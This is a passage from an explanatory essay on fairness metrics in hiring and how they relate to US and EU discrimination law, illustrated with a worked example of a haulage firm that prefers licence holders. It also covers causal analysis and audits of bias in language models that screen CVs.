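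The user first names an attribute that may legitimately explain a difference, such as the licence. For each value *e* of the attribute, the method takes the average of the men's and women's selection rates:

*P*\*(selected | *e*) = ½ [*P*(selected | *e*, men) + *P*(selected | *e*, women)].

The explained part of the gap is then

*D*(explained) = Σₑ [*P*(*e* | men) − *P*(*e* | women)] × *P*\*(selected | *e*),

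and the unexplained part is the total gap minus this. In other words, the explained part is the gap that would remain if men and women with the same licence status had the same chance of selection. For the haulage firm it is

(0.6 − 0.4) × 0.5 + (0.4 − 0.6) × 0.1 = 0.10 − 0.02 = 0.08.

This accounts for the whole gap between 34% and 26%. The firm's explanation fails the two-step test from Pisa unless the analyst relaxes the test a great deal, but this method accepts it in full.

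The first row of the table shows the firm's actual decisions, and the other two change its selection rates.

| Selected with a licence | Selected without one | Total gap | Explained | Unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% of men, 50% of women | 10% of men, 10% of women | 8 points | 8 points | 0 |
| 50% of men, 40% of women | 10% of men, 10% of women | 12 points | 7 points | 5 points |
| 60% of men, 40% of women | 0% of men, 20% of women | 8 points | 8 points | 0 |

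In the second row, the firm treats licensed women worse than licensed men. The method would remove the unexplained five points by changing training labels among the licence holders until both sexes had a rate of 45%. It would not remove the other seven points.

The demographer Evelyn Kitagawa had already split differences between rates in the same way in 1955. Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders gave this method a legal meaning by calling the unexplained part illegal discrimination. Hajian's *Simultaneous Discrimination Prevention and Privacy Protection in Data Publishing and Mining* (2013) similarly separated "explainable" from "unexplainable" discrimination in patterns that companies might publish.

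Calling the unexplained part illegal goes too far, because it may have a good cause that nobody recorded. The explained part may also be unlawful. If the firm were hiring for its accounts office, the formula would still give eight explained points, because it doesn't take the job into account. Under this method, the law or experts decide which attributes are acceptable, so somebody has to settle the question of business necessity before the calculation starts. Bonchi and colleagues add that if a woman's income is lower because of her sex, refusing her a loan for low income can itself be discrimination. Researchers later developed this idea with causal models.

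The same comparison leads to conditional demographic parity, which requires equal selection rates among people with the same value of the accepted attribute:

*P*(selected | *e*, men) = *P*(selected | *e*, women) for every *e*.

Whenever conditional demographic parity holds, the unexplained part is zero. But the unexplained part can also be zero when parity doesn't hold. In the third row of the table, the firm favours men among licence holders and women among everyone else, so the two differences cancel out, as in Connecticut's "bottom line" defence in *Teal*. Conditional demographic parity is therefore the better standard for checking an employer's decisions. In 2020, European lawyers proposed a related measure for use in court.

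### The four-fifths rule becomes a definition

Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, did not require anyone to name an acceptable attribute. They defined a set of decisions as having disparate impact if

*P*(selected | minority) / *P*(selected | majority) ≤ 0.8.

"Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact" (2015) acknowledges that its definition of disparate impact is a simplification. It notes that the U.S. Supreme Court had resisted a "rigid mathematical formula", that the definition ignores statistical significance, and that business necessity can excuse a disparate impact. But neither the paper's test for whether data could lead to disparate impact nor its method for altering such data takes business necessity into account.

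The test starts from the observation that a selection procedure can produce a gap between men and women only if its inputs carry some information about sex. An auditor therefore tries to predict each applicant's sex from the other data and calculates the balanced error rate, the average of the error rates for men and for women. Pure guessing gives 50%. Any selection can itself serve as a prediction, if the auditor guesses that everyone selected is a man and everyone rejected is a woman. Feldman and colleagues proved that if the selection breaks the four-fifths rule, the balanced error rate of this guess is at most

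½ − β/8,

where β is the share of women selected. If even the best possible predictor does worse than this, no procedure that uses the data and selects that share of women can break the rule.

The haulage firm selects 26% of women, so the limit is 46.75%. An auditor who guesses that licence holders are men and everyone else is a woman will misclassify 40% of each sex. This is below the limit, so the data fail the test. That is the right result, because an employer that took every licence holder and nobody else would have a selection ratio of 0.67. The test becomes much harder to pass when few people get the job. For an employer that selects 1% of women, the limit is 49.875%, and almost any useful fact about applicants will predict sex with a lower error rate than that.

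To repair data that fail, the method replaces each person's score with one that depends only on their rank within their own group. In the paper's invented example, women average 550 on a test with a standard deviation of 100, and men average 400 with a standard deviation of 50. A woman with 750 and a man with 500 are both two standard deviations above their group's average, so both receive 625. After the repair, men and women have the same distribution of scores. A user worried about losing too much accuracy can move each score only part of the way toward its repaired value.

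*Certifying and Removing Disparate Impact* (2015) tested its repair method on three datasets that broke the four-fifths rule, and raised the ratio in each above 0.8. It measured accuracy as one minus the balanced error rate. In a US census dataset of 48,842 people, full repair by sex reduced accuracy in predicting who earned more than $50,000 from about 74% to 72%. In the German credit data, where the protected characteristic was age, accuracy fell from about 72% to 50%, no better than guessing. The third dataset covered the 118 firefighters who took the promotion exams in *Ricci*. On the census and credit data, the method was more accurate than earlier ones at any given level of fairness, using the earlier researchers' own measure.

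The German result could mean that the bank's ratings relied on age-related information that had little to do with creditworthiness, or that the repair removed information that was relevant to it. A court would need to know which, but the accuracy figures cannot show this because they were calculated on the assumption that the bank's ratings were correct. The paper acknowledges that labels such as these ratings may be faulty and that lower accuracy can be desirable if past decisions were discriminatory.

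An American employer that repaired test scores in this way would probably break section 703(l), because the method ranks people only against their own group, as the US Employment Service once did. Feldman and colleagues remark that their approach resembles practices under legal scrutiny, and that after *Ricci* any repair of disparate impact risks becoming disparate treatment. The method also has a practical problem, because if the haulage firm repaired its applicants' years of driving experience, some women's records would show experience they do not have.

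### What software developers kept

*The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (Watkins, McKenna and Chen, 2022) traces how computer scientists turned a rule of thumb for federal agencies into a general definition of disparate impact. Their definition treats any ratio below four fifths as disparate impact, whatever the decision is about, rather than as evidence to which an employer may respond.

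Feldman and colleagues also compare each group with the majority instead of the group with the highest selection rate. Suppose an employer selects 30% of white applicants, who are the majority, 30% of Black applicants and 45% of Asian applicants. The ratio for Black applicants is 0.67 under the Guidelines but 1 under the newer definition, so there appears to be no disparity.

Watkins and colleagues object that a single ratio replaces everything else the parties to a lawsuit argue about, including the employer's defence. They are right about the defence, but they go too far in calling the ratio irrelevant to a court's finding. In *Ricci*, the Supreme Court noted that minority candidates' pass rates were well below the 80% standard. The criticism applies more to later software than to the work of Feldman and colleagues, who at least mentioned business necessity.

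In February 2022 Watkins and colleagues examined seven software toolkits that developers use to check models for bias. Six suggested an 80% threshold, including products for lenders, to whom the Guidelines do not apply. Aequitas also applied the threshold to other measures, such as the false positive rate. Audit-AI described it as "the legal requirement enforced by the EEOC". Microsoft's Fairlearn suggested no threshold and called its measure a selection rate ratio. But Watkins and colleagues found a data scientist who had looked for a threshold in Fairlearn and, finding none, had taken 80% from IBM's toolkit.

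Researchers also kept the simple ratio. *Bias Mitigation Methods for Binary Classification Decision-Making Systems* (Waller, Rodrigues and Cocarascu, 2023) reviewed 33 bias mitigation methods from 25 prominent papers. The five group measures that at least two of these methods used include demographic parity and the disparate impact ratio, but not conditional demographic parity. Methods for discovering discrimination also struggled to gain acceptance among lawyers. Ruggieri and Turini wrote in *A KDD Process for Discrimination Discovery* that practitioners and legal scholars would accept them only if computer scientists supplied case studies and better methods.

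The choice of data may help explain why the defence disappeared. According to Waller and colleagues, 32 of the 33 methods were tested on the census data, and only two on the *Ricci* exams. The census data show who earned more than $50,000, an outcome that no single employer decided. A researcher can calculate a ratio from such data, but there is no specific job to analyse and no employer who could justify the gap.

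## Since 2016: whether accurate prediction justifies a disparity

Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders could split a gap into explained and unexplained parts only after someone had decided that the licence was an acceptable explanation. Machine learning seems to make that decision unnecessary. The employer chooses what it wants from its staff, and a program finds the facts about applicants that predict it. If the predictions are accurate, the employer can argue that those facts must be job related.

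In *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, Barocas and Selbst (2016) warned that American law might accept accurate prediction as a justification for a disparity. They wrote that, under the case law and the Uniform Guidelines, an employer can justify a practice as a business necessity when its results predict job performance. Data mining, the search for patterns in large datasets, is designed to find correlations that allow such predictions. Unless claimants have a practical way to show that the correlations are spurious, Title VII "would appear to bless" the practice, even though the correlations will often reflect past prejudice.

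### Models that are too good

Barocas and Selbst set out this reasoning most clearly in evidence they gave to the EEOC the year before, *Written Testimony of Solon Barocas* (2015). They assumed a court that asks whether a practice is job related and does not take "necessity" very strictly. Such a court first considers whether the target, meaning what the employer is predicting, is relevant to the job. If it isn't, the employer loses, however good the predictions are. If it is, the employer has to show that the model predicts the target, and a statistically significant correlation may be enough.

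A model that predicts well because it reflects a real inequality is much harder for a claimant to challenge than one that predicts badly. Evolv, a company that helped employers predict how long staff would stay, found that the distance between home and work was one of the best predictors. Because housing in American cities is racially segregated, distance also correlates with race. Evolv left distance out of its model, but other companies did not. An employer that used it could correctly argue that staff turnover is expensive and that distance predicts it.

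According to *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025), firms often defend AI systems by arguing that their algorithm is the most accurate possible, that the business needs this accuracy, and that the disparity is unavoidable at that level of accuracy. Some researchers write as if this argument were already established law. For example, Patty and Penn (2022), in *Algorithmic Fairness and Statistical Discrimination*, write that disparate impact is not illegal if the factor causing it is "sufficiently correlated with job performance".

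Accurate prediction does not always justify a disparity under US law. A claimant can still win by proving a less discriminatory alternative, and Albemarle lost even though some of its test scores correlated significantly with its supervisors' rankings. In the Third Circuit, *Lanning* also requires a cut-off to measure the minimum qualifications for the job. Barocas and Selbst thought that a rule this strict would reject faulty models but "all but halt" data mining. Their warning that accurate prediction could justify a disparity therefore applies mainly to courts that require only a "manifest relationship" between a criterion and the job.

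### How an accurate model can mislead

A model's accuracy is only as informative as the target it predicts. A target such as punctuality can put one group at a disadvantage, so Barocas and Selbst want employers to consider the effects of each possible target before building a model.

Employers may choose length of service as the outcome for a hiring model to predict because every payroll system records it. Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee (2026) observe in *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* that length of service also reflects working conditions and the other jobs open to people. If women leave a firm because their supervisors harass them, a model can correctly predict that women will leave sooner. A firm that relied on this prediction would be rejecting women because of its own failings, and could cite the model's accuracy to justify doing so.

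To see what can go wrong with the other ingredients, suppose somebody trained all 200 applicants for the driving job and found that half of the men and half of the women would do the job well.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Would do the job well, has a licence | 45 | 30 |
| Would do the job well, has no licence | 5 | 20 |
| Would not do it well, has a licence | 15 | 10 |
| Would not do it well, has no licence | 35 | 40 |

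Of the 100 people with a licence, 75 would do well, compared with 25 of the 100 without one. The phi coefficient, the statistic used in the *Albemarle* study, is (75 × 75 − 25 × 25) / 10,000 = 0.5. That is high for a hiring criterion, and the firm could reasonably say it has validated its preference for licence holders.

Now suppose that the firm's supervisors distrust drivers who learned on the job and rate all of them as poor. The 25 good drivers without a licence are now recorded as poor, and the correlation rises from 0.5 to 0.77. The labels are less accurate, but the licence looks like a better predictor because it now also predicts the supervisors' prejudice. Barocas and Selbst told the EEOC that a model built on biased data will perform well on standard tests of validity, since there are no unbiased data to compare it with.

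Even with honest supervisors, the firm learns only about the people it hires. Of its 60 recruits a year, four men and six women have no licence. On average, two of these women do well each year, compared with one of the men every two years. The firm would need several years of records to notice that women without a licence are far better prospects than men without one. If it stopped hiring people without a licence, it would never find out. Barocas and Selbst describe the same problem with older workers. If a company employs only a few, and those who excel have different backgrounds from their younger colleagues, a program will mostly learn to recognise the younger workers who excel.

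### Kim's reply: a correlation is not enough

Employers sometimes cannot explain a correlation. One study found that employees who had installed their own web browser stayed in their jobs longer than those who used the preinstalled one. Another found that people who "liked" curly fries on Facebook tended to be more intelligent. Kim (2017), in *Data-Driven Discrimination at Work*, uses these examples to argue that the usual defence, that a practice is job related, makes little sense for data mining. The program selects variables because they correlate with something about the job, so if "job related" just means "correlated", every such model passes and the legal test is a tautology.

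Kim would require an employer whose model has a disparate impact to prove that it is "statistically valid and substantively meaningful". To meet the first requirement, the employer would have to show that no errors, gaps or biases in the data distort the results. Kim puts this burden on the employer because a claimant would have to audit hundreds of thousands of records that the vendor will probably call trade secrets. To meet the second, the employer would have to explain what the model measures and why that matters for the job, and would lose if nobody could tell. Unlike the Supreme Court in *Teal*, Kim would let employers defend a biased algorithm by showing that the whole selection process is not biased.

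In a large dataset, even a very weak correlation can be statistically significant. Among 100,000 employees, for example, a correlation of 0.01 with job performance is significant, although it accounts for only a ten-thousandth of the variation in performance. *Applying Old Rules to New Tools*, a law review article, proposes that courts stop relying on statistical significance and ask whether a correlation is reasonable grounds for a decision. It argues that validation should focus on whether a tool is based on the essential and important functions of the job.

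Kim arguably asks more of algorithms than the Guidelines require of written tests. An employer with a good criterion-related study has never had to explain why its test works. A predictor can also be useful without causing what it predicts. As Mukundan and colleagues note, doctors diagnose diseases from symptoms, which are effects.

But an unexplained correlation can easily stop holding. If applicants hear that a firm prefers people who install their own browser, they can install one, and the choice of browser will no longer indicate anything about them. Kim's second requirement also has a legal rationale, since a court that does not know what a model measures can hardly judge whether a less discriminatory alternative would measure it equally well.

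### Equal opportunity and equalised odds

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) makes two objections to demographic parity, which requires selecting the same share of each group. An employer can choose men carefully and women at random and still satisfy it. Demographic parity can also rule out perfect decisions. If 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women would do a job well, an employer that hired exactly those 100 people would violate it.

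They proposed to compare only people with the same true outcome. Under equal opportunity, men and women who would do the job well have the same chance of selection:

*P*(selected | would do well, men) = *P*(selected | would do well, women).

Equalised odds adds the same condition for people who would not do well. Both measures allow a gap in selection rates that comes from a difference in true performance, and a perfect predictor always satisfies them. They resemble business necessity in this respect, although neither requires "doing well" to be relevant to the job.

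The haulage firm selects 50% of applicants with a licence and 10% of those without. Assume that within each of these groups it cannot tell who will do well. Of the 50 good men, it selects on average

0.5 × 45 + 0.1 × 5 = 23,

and of the 50 good women

0.5 × 30 + 0.1 × 20 = 17.

So among people who would do well, men have a 46% chance of selection and women 34%. Among people who would not do well, the rates are 22% for men and 18% for women, so equalised odds fails as well.

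The firm has validated its criterion and treats men and women with the same licence status alike, which satisfies conditional demographic parity. The gap arises because 20 of the 50 women who would do the job well have no licence, compared with five of the 50 such men. Perhaps men were more likely to have got a licence in an earlier job. The firm would have trouble noticing this from its own staff, since 68% of the men and 65% of the women it hires do well.

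The preference for licence holders fits the Guidelines' definition of an unfair test, because women hold the licence less often although they would drive just as well. *Algorithmic Accountability*, a more recent paper from the University of California, Berkeley, proposes an "input accountability test", which checks whether a model input systematically penalises otherwise qualified members of a protected group. The licence would presumably fail this test too.

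Hardt and colleagues showed how to correct a finished model without retraining it, by treating the same score differently depending on a person's group. For the haulage firm, this method produces the earlier plan to select 60% of licensed women and 43% of licensed men.

| | Good men selected | Good women selected | Good drivers among 60 recruits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current preference for licence holders | 46% | 34% | 40 |
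| Different rates for women and men with a licence | 40% | 40% | 40 |
| No preference for licence holders | 30% | 30% | 30 |

The second plan satisfies equalised odds without lowering the quality of the firm's drivers. But it uses different cut-offs for men and women, which the law restricts.

A better remedy is to collect better information. Hardt and colleagues argue that their measure encourages this because it shifts the burden of poor predictions from the disadvantaged group to the decision-maker. If the firm gave every applicant a road test that reliably identified the 100 good drivers, it could choose 60 of them without considering sex and would, on average, hire 30 men and 30 women. In *Dothard*, the Supreme Court similarly suggested that Alabama could test applicants' strength directly.

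This analysis depends on knowing who would really do well. With the prejudiced supervisors, the records would show only 45 good men and 30 good women, all with licences. The firm selects exactly half of each group, so it would appear to satisfy equal opportunity.

### The conflict with calibration

Many employers would prefer a calibrated score. When a calibrated model gives applicants a 70% chance of doing well, about 70% of the men and about 70% of the women do. Without calibration, the same score corresponds to different success rates in different groups.

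Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (2016) that calibration usually conflicts with a version of equalised odds for scores. Let *p* be the share of a group who would do well, *x* their average score and *y* the average score of everyone else. In a calibrated model, the scores in each group add up to the number of people who do well, so *px* + (1 − *p*)*y* = *p*, or

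*p*(1 − *x*) = (1 − *p*)*y*.

Equalised odds requires *x* and *y* to be the same for men and women. If *p* differs between them, the equation can hold for both only when *x* is 1 and *y* is 0, which means perfect prediction.

Yes-or-no decisions have the same problem. Suppose again that 60 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women would do well, and that an employer selects half of the good candidates of each sex, 30 men and 20 women. If two thirds of its recruits of each sex do well, it must also have selected 15 men and 10 women who do not do well. That is 38% of the unsuitable men but 17% of the unsuitable women. Alexandra Chouldechova proved the general result in *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (2017), a study of software that predicts reoffending. *Fairness Metrics* (2020) points out that equal opportunity alone can still hold, as it does here, if the employer accepts unequal error rates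 among people who would not do well.

The haulage firm cannot use this conflict as an excuse, because equal shares of its male and female applicants would do well.

By the mid-1970s, psychologists studying educational and employment tests already had several fairness measures and knew that they were incompatible, according to Regoli, Castelnovo and colleagues (2023) in *Fair Enough?*. That work had mostly ended by the close of the decade, probably in part because researchers could not agree on what makes a difference unfair.

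### What should a hiring tool have to prove?

Research from 2026 mostly supports Kim's view. Like the Guidelines, *From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment, recommends that employers start by analyzing the job. It recommends that they then test whether scores predict later performance, rather than whether they match recruiters' opinions, and compare errors across groups. The review cites the Society for Industrial and Organizational Psychology, the American professional body for this field, which recommended in 2023 that AI assessments face the same scrutiny as traditional ones.

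Many employers use a general-purpose language model to rank CVs and have no performance data for it. Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, designed a test for this situation. For each of 186 real job advertisements, they generated a CV with all the required qualifications, then made weaker versions by removing required qualifications and stronger ones by adding preferred qualifications. A good screener should always choose the stronger of two CVs and decline to choose between two that differ only in wording and in signs of race or sex.

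Larger and newer models did better on the first task. Claude Sonnet 4, a 2025 model, chose correctly in 96% of pairs. But the models did not reliably decline to choose between equal candidates, and for some jobs, such as software engineer, some favoured Black and female candidates.

A model that fails this test should not be used to rank applicants, but passing proves less, as Castleman and colleagues acknowledge. They call the first measure "criterion validity", but unlike criterion-related validity in the Guidelines, it uses no data on job performance. The test treats whatever the advertisement asks for as relevant. If the accounts office advertised for someone with a lorry licence, a model that always preferred licence holders would get a perfect score.

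*When AI Should Not Decide* (2026) tests an interview system that checks whether a candidate's answer contains enough evidence to act on. An incomplete answer may leave a skill unproven without showing that the candidate lacks it. The system gave usable recommendations more often than the three alternatives, but it disagreed more often with the provisional reference judgments. All the answers were synthetic. The paper acknowledges that having enough evidence to make a recommendation is different from having measured competence.

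Mukundan and colleagues would require institutions to write a "Validity Case" for each claim a decision relies on, setting out the evidence, the assumptions and the limits of the claim's use. In their example, an employer predicts how long applicants will stay, infers that those with low predictions lack diligence, and rejects them. Accurate predictions support only the first step. If the evidence did not support the inference about diligence and the rejections, the employer would have to use the tool more narrowly, find more evidence or reconsider its decisions. In a proportionality test, the benefits of a prediction would count only to the extent that the employer had substantiated it.

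The haulage firm could easily argue that licence holders are more likely to drive well, but it would struggle to justify treating the lack of a licence as a sign that someone cannot learn to drive well. Of the 100 applicants without a licence, 25 would make good drivers, and 20 of those are women.

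## Since 2017: separating permitted from forbidden causes

The haulage firm selects fewer women than men because fewer of the women have a licence. The main fairness metrics up to 2016 only compare rates, so they cannot identify such a cause. From 2017, several groups of computer scientists tried to measure how much each cause contributes to a gap, so that a court or an employer could accept some causes and reject others.

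### What a causal graph contains

Their starting point is a causal graph, a diagram with an arrow from one variable to another if the first may directly affect the second. The haulage firm's graph has two paths from sex to selection:

- sex → licence → selection
- sex → selection

The first path is indirect because it runs through the licence. The second is direct and matters only if the firm treats men and women differently when they have the same licence status.

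A path-specific effect is the part of the gap that comes through a chosen causal path. To find it, the analyst imagines changing an applicant's sex only along that path. If the firm treated the women as men but they kept their own licences, it would still select 26% of them, so the direct effect is zero. If the women also held licences as often as the men do, it would select 34%, so the indirect effect is eight points. Žliobaitė, Kamiran and Calders would have called these eight points "explained". The causal version requires more assumptions, but it can handle several paths at once.

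Causal analysis can also reveal discrimination that overall hiring rates hide. *Fair Inference on Outcomes* (Nabi and Shpitser, 2017) describes a hypothetical employer that hires 5.95% of applicants with a criminal conviction and 5.15% of those without one, so it appears to slightly favour people with convictions. But it hires only 6% of men with convictions, compared with 20% of other men, and 1% of women with convictions, compared with 5% of other women. The overall rates are misleading because nearly everyone with a conviction is a man, and the employer favours men. If convictions were distributed at random, it would hire 3.5% of people with one and 12.5% of people without.

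### Resolving variables and proxies

The computer scientist Judea Pearl had already used a causal graph to analyse the Berkeley admissions. In *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017), Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues developed the idea from two opposite starting points.

A sceptic suspects every causal path from sex to the decision unless it passes through a "resolving variable", a variable that sex influences in a way people accept as non-discriminatory. If the licence counts as a resolving variable, the haulage firm's decisions are acceptable. If there are no resolving variables, no path from sex to the decision may remain, which is a causal version of demographic parity. If the only resolving variable is whether someone would really do the job well, the result resembles equalised odds.

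Someone more benevolent accepts every causal path except those that run through a proxy, such as a name. Leaving the proxy out of the model may not be enough, because the proxy can affect other inputs. Suppose a proxy *P* adds β*P* to another input *X*, and the model's score is λ₁*P* + λ₂*X*. The proxy's total influence on the score is then λ₁ + λ₂β, which is zero only if λ₁ = −λ₂β. The model must therefore include the proxy as an input to cancel its influence. An American employer that did this with first names would come close to adjusting scores by sex, which section 703(l) forbids.

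Kilbertus and colleagues also proved that statistics alone cannot in general show whether a model's predictions contain unresolved discrimination, because different causal graphs can produce the same figures. The haulage firm's rates would be the same if managers had marked women down but the women had done better at interview by exactly enough to offset it. Without a record of the interview scores, nobody could tell the two cases apart from the figures.

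Nabi and Shpitser let the user forbid particular paths and stressed that the choice depends on the job. A fitness test, for example, may be appropriate for construction workers but not for accountants. Their method finds a model that fits the data as closely as possible while keeping the effect along the forbidden paths within set limits.

*Counterfactual Fairness* (2017) compared each decision with the one the same person would have received had their protected characteristic been different. Its main definition counted the characteristic's whole effect as unfair, but a supplement added a version that counted only effects along chosen causal paths. *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness* (Chiappa and Gillam, 2018) provided a method for that kind of definition. Chiappa and Gillam objected that Nabi and Shpitser's model had to ignore individual information about anything on a forbidden path.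 If sex affects driving experience and the user forbids that path, Nabi and Shpitser's model gives a woman with five years' experience no more credit for it than a woman with one. Chiappa and Gillam's method adjusts the figure instead, so if being a woman reduces experience by two years on average, it treats her five years as seven. This keeps more information, but it has the same legal problem as Feldman and colleagues' repaired scores.

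### The standard fairness model

A complete graph of a real workplace could need dozens of arrows. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022), in *Causal Fairness Analysis*, proposed a template, the standard fairness model, that sorts the variables into four groups:

- the protected characteristic, such as sex
- confounders, which may be associated with the characteristic although it does not cause them, such as age
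- mediators, which the characteristic may affect, such as education or the licence
- the outcome, such as selection or pay.

The gap between two groups then has three parts. The direct effect bypasses the mediators, the indirect effect runs through them, and the spurious effect comes from the confounders. If male applicants happened to be older and the firm preferred older drivers, the resulting gap would be spurious. "Spurious" refers only to how the gap arises, so a court could still find that the preference has a disparate impact on women.

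The user next decides which variables count as business necessities. In the basic version, this set can contain the confounders, the mediators, both or neither. Plečko and Bareinboim treat any direct effect as evidence of disparate treatment. They treat an indirect or spurious effect as evidence of disparate impact unless its variables are in the set. The choice of set largely determines the result. In the experiments in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity* (2023), an empty set brought the results closest to demographic parity but furthest from predictive parity, which requires the same prediction to be equally reliable for each group.

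One of Plečko and Bareinboim's examples uses 2018 US census data on government employees, in which men earned on average $14,000 a year more than women. They estimated a direct effect of $9,980 and an indirect effect of $5,126 through marital status, education and information about work. They go too far in calling the direct effect evidence of disparate treatment, because "direct" only means that the effect did not pass through a variable in the data. It could therefore include differences in responsibilities that nobody recorded. Grouping the mediators is also crude, because an employer could not defend paying more for education without also defending paying more for marriage. Plečko and Bareinboim offer a more detailed version that can separate the two.

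### Weak and strong business necessity

Even a justified score can produce an unjustified gap once an employer applies a cut-off. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, imagine a company that used to hire 49% of its female applicants and 51% of its male ones. A model whose only input is the applicant's sex gives every woman a score of 0.49 and every man 0.51. If the company hires everyone who scores at least 0.5, it takes all the men and none of the women, widening the gap from two percentage points to 100.

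They therefore separate a path's effect on the score from the further effect of turning scores into decisions. For an individual, this further effect is the decision (1 or 0) minus the score. They then set different conditions for each kind of path.

| Status of the path | Effect on the score | Further effect of the cut-off |
|---|---|---|
| Not a business necessity | Must be zero | Must be zero |
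| Weak business necessity | Must equal the path's effect on the real outcome | Must be zero |
| Strong business necessity | Must equal the path's effect on the real outcome | May be any size |

Suppose the haulage firm gives licence holders 75 points and everyone else 25, matching the percentage of each group who would do the job well. Men average 55 points and women 45, a gap of ten. If the firm then hires everyone with more than 50 points, it takes 60% of the men and 40% of the women, so the cut-off doubles the gap to 20 percentage points. Strong necessity permits this increase, but weak necessity does not.

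The distinction is useful because an employer can easily validate a score and forget to validate the cut-off. But neither version matches American law. In *Lanning*, the court asked whether SEPTA's cut-off measured the minimum qualifications for the job, not whether it widened a gap. A cut-off could pass that test and still fail weak necessity, or the reverse. The conditions also take the "real outcome" as given. In the example, that outcome is the company's own past hiring, so a model could meet the first condition for strong necessity by reproducing old prejudice exactly.

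### PopResume: five patterns in AI scores

Researchers have since used path-specific effects to audit language models that score CVs. In *PopResume*, Yu, Park and Moon (2026) generated 60,884 artificial CVs for nurses, schoolteachers, software developers, accountants and construction labourers. They used US population surveys to reproduce how sex, race, age, education, experience and place of residence are related, and chose names typical of each group, whereas earlier audits often changed only the name on a CV.

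Four language models received the CVs as text. Four vision-language models, which can also process images, received them as pictures with and without a synthetic photograph. Each model scored the applicant's suitability from 0 to 100. Five occupations, three formats, two protected characteristics and four models per format made 120 cases.

The audit treats education and years of experience as business necessities, and treats names and addresses (in practice, the US state) as forbidden proxies. It calls the path through proxies "redlining", after the practice of refusing services to certain neighbourhoods. The total effect is the sum of the direct effect and the effects through qualifications and proxies. Yu and colleagues found five patterns, and a case can show more than one. In the table's examples, a positive number means an advantage for men over women or for white applicants over others.

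| Pattern | Cases | Example | Total | Direct | Qualifications | Proxies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct effect, though the CV does not state sex or race | 49 of 80 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, accountants, sex | 1.08 | 5.25 | 2.03 | −6.21 |
| Direct and indirect effects cancel out | 6 of 120 | GPT-4o-mini, software developers, sex | −0.03 | −0.88 | 1.63 | −0.78 |
| Effect through qualifications only | 6 of 120 | Llama 3.1 8B, teachers, sex | 0.98 | 0.09 | 0.83 | 0.05 |
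| Effect through proxies only | 6 of 120 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, software developers, race | −0.77 | −0.06 | 0.05 | −0.75 |
| Effects through both qualifications and proxies | 53 of 120 | Llama 3.1 8B, software developers, sex | 1.19 | −0.11 | 2.76 | −1.46 |

The second row best shows why the method is useful. GPT-4o-mini's average scores for male and female developers were almost the same, so an auditor who compared only those averages would miss that the model scored men higher through their qualifications and lower, by about the same amount, through other routes.

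Adding photographs made some models much more biased. InternVL2-8B, a vision-language model, favoured male construction labourers by 0.07 points without a photo and by 7.16 points with one, and nearly all of the increase came from the direct effect. The direct effect grew noticeably in 8 of the 20 pairs that Yu and colleagues compared. Most of the other effects were a few points or less, although a cut-off could magnify them.

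The first pattern is less convincing. A model that sees only a text CV can infer an applicant's sex only from what is on the CV, such as the name, and the audit already counts names as a proxy. The "direct" effect may therefore be partly an effect of names that the analysis did not capture. Yu and colleagues sorted first names into broad categories, such as male-typical, female-typical and neutral, to make the estimates stable, but this discards detail. Few women have male-typical names, so the data contain little evidence about how a model would treat them. This could help explain the large, opposite effects in the table's first row. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have not tested whether their method recovers a bias of known size, and suggest doing so by planting one in a model.

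### A permitted variable is not a justified practice

PopResume treats education as a business necessity in all five occupations, including construction labouring. The audit doesn't check whether people need the education to do the job, so Duke Power's diploma requirement would have worked through a permitted path. Yu and colleagues accept that their categories are only one possibility and that the fairness of a path depends on law and context. *Fair Risk Minimization under Causal Path-Specific Effect Constraints* (2024) likewise leaves the choice of forbidden paths to ethical standards and the setting.

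Letting users choose the categories does not fully answer the objection, because courts ask whether a practice is justified, not whether a variable is. The haulage firm may have good reason to give the licence some weight but no good reason to reject everyone without one, and the causal path runs through the licence in both cases. A graph of the firm's current decisions also leaves out the road test or extra training the firm could have used instead, so the graph cannot show whether a less discriminatory alternative exists.

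Path-specific effects fit the law better where a court wants to know how much of a gap a good reason explains, as in *Enderby*. A causal estimate could help a national court work out how much of the pay difference came from the shortage of pharmacists, if it had first decided that the shortage was a good reason.

A permitted path can also mislead if another path offsets it. Half of the haulage firm's male applicants and half of its female applicants would do the job well, but among those without a licence, 12.5% of the men would, compared with 33% of the women. If the women kept their own licences but had the men's success rates, 37.5% of them would do well instead of 50%. The direct effect of sex on performance therefore favours women by 12.5 points, and the indirect effect through the licence favours men by the same amount. A firm that permits the licence path and forbids the direct one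 keeps the men's advantage and removes the women's, although the two groups are equally capable. The women's advantage presumably comes from something nobody recorded, such as practice with vans, and the firm would do better to test for that.

Every such estimate depends on the graph. Plečko and Bareinboim point out that the main assumptions are the missing arrows, since each one rules out an effect. The standard model assumes that no unrecorded factor affects both the licence and selection. If applicants with relatives in the trade find it easier to get a licence and also have someone to recommend them, the analyst will attribute some of the relatives' influence to the licence. Adding more applicants to the data will not correct this error. Nabi and Shpitser would rather leave a problem unsolved than apply a correction that the data cannot support. Defenders of causal graphs usually argue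 that simpler metrics need assumptions too, and that a graph at least makes them explicit, so the other side can dispute them. That is an advantage in court, but only for a party that can afford an expert.

Qualifications may also reflect past discrimination. Plečko and Bareinboim reproduce Berkeley's 14-point admissions gap with a simplified model in which 70% of men and 50% of women apply to science departments. Those departments admit 80% of applicants, and the others admit 10%. Sex has no direct effect on admission in this model, so if department choice is a permitted cause, the whole gap is permitted. Yet they attribute the difference in choices to "various societal pressures". Before treating department choice as permitted, the analyst has to make a moral judgment about whether such pressures may count against applicants.

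### Can sex or race be a cause?

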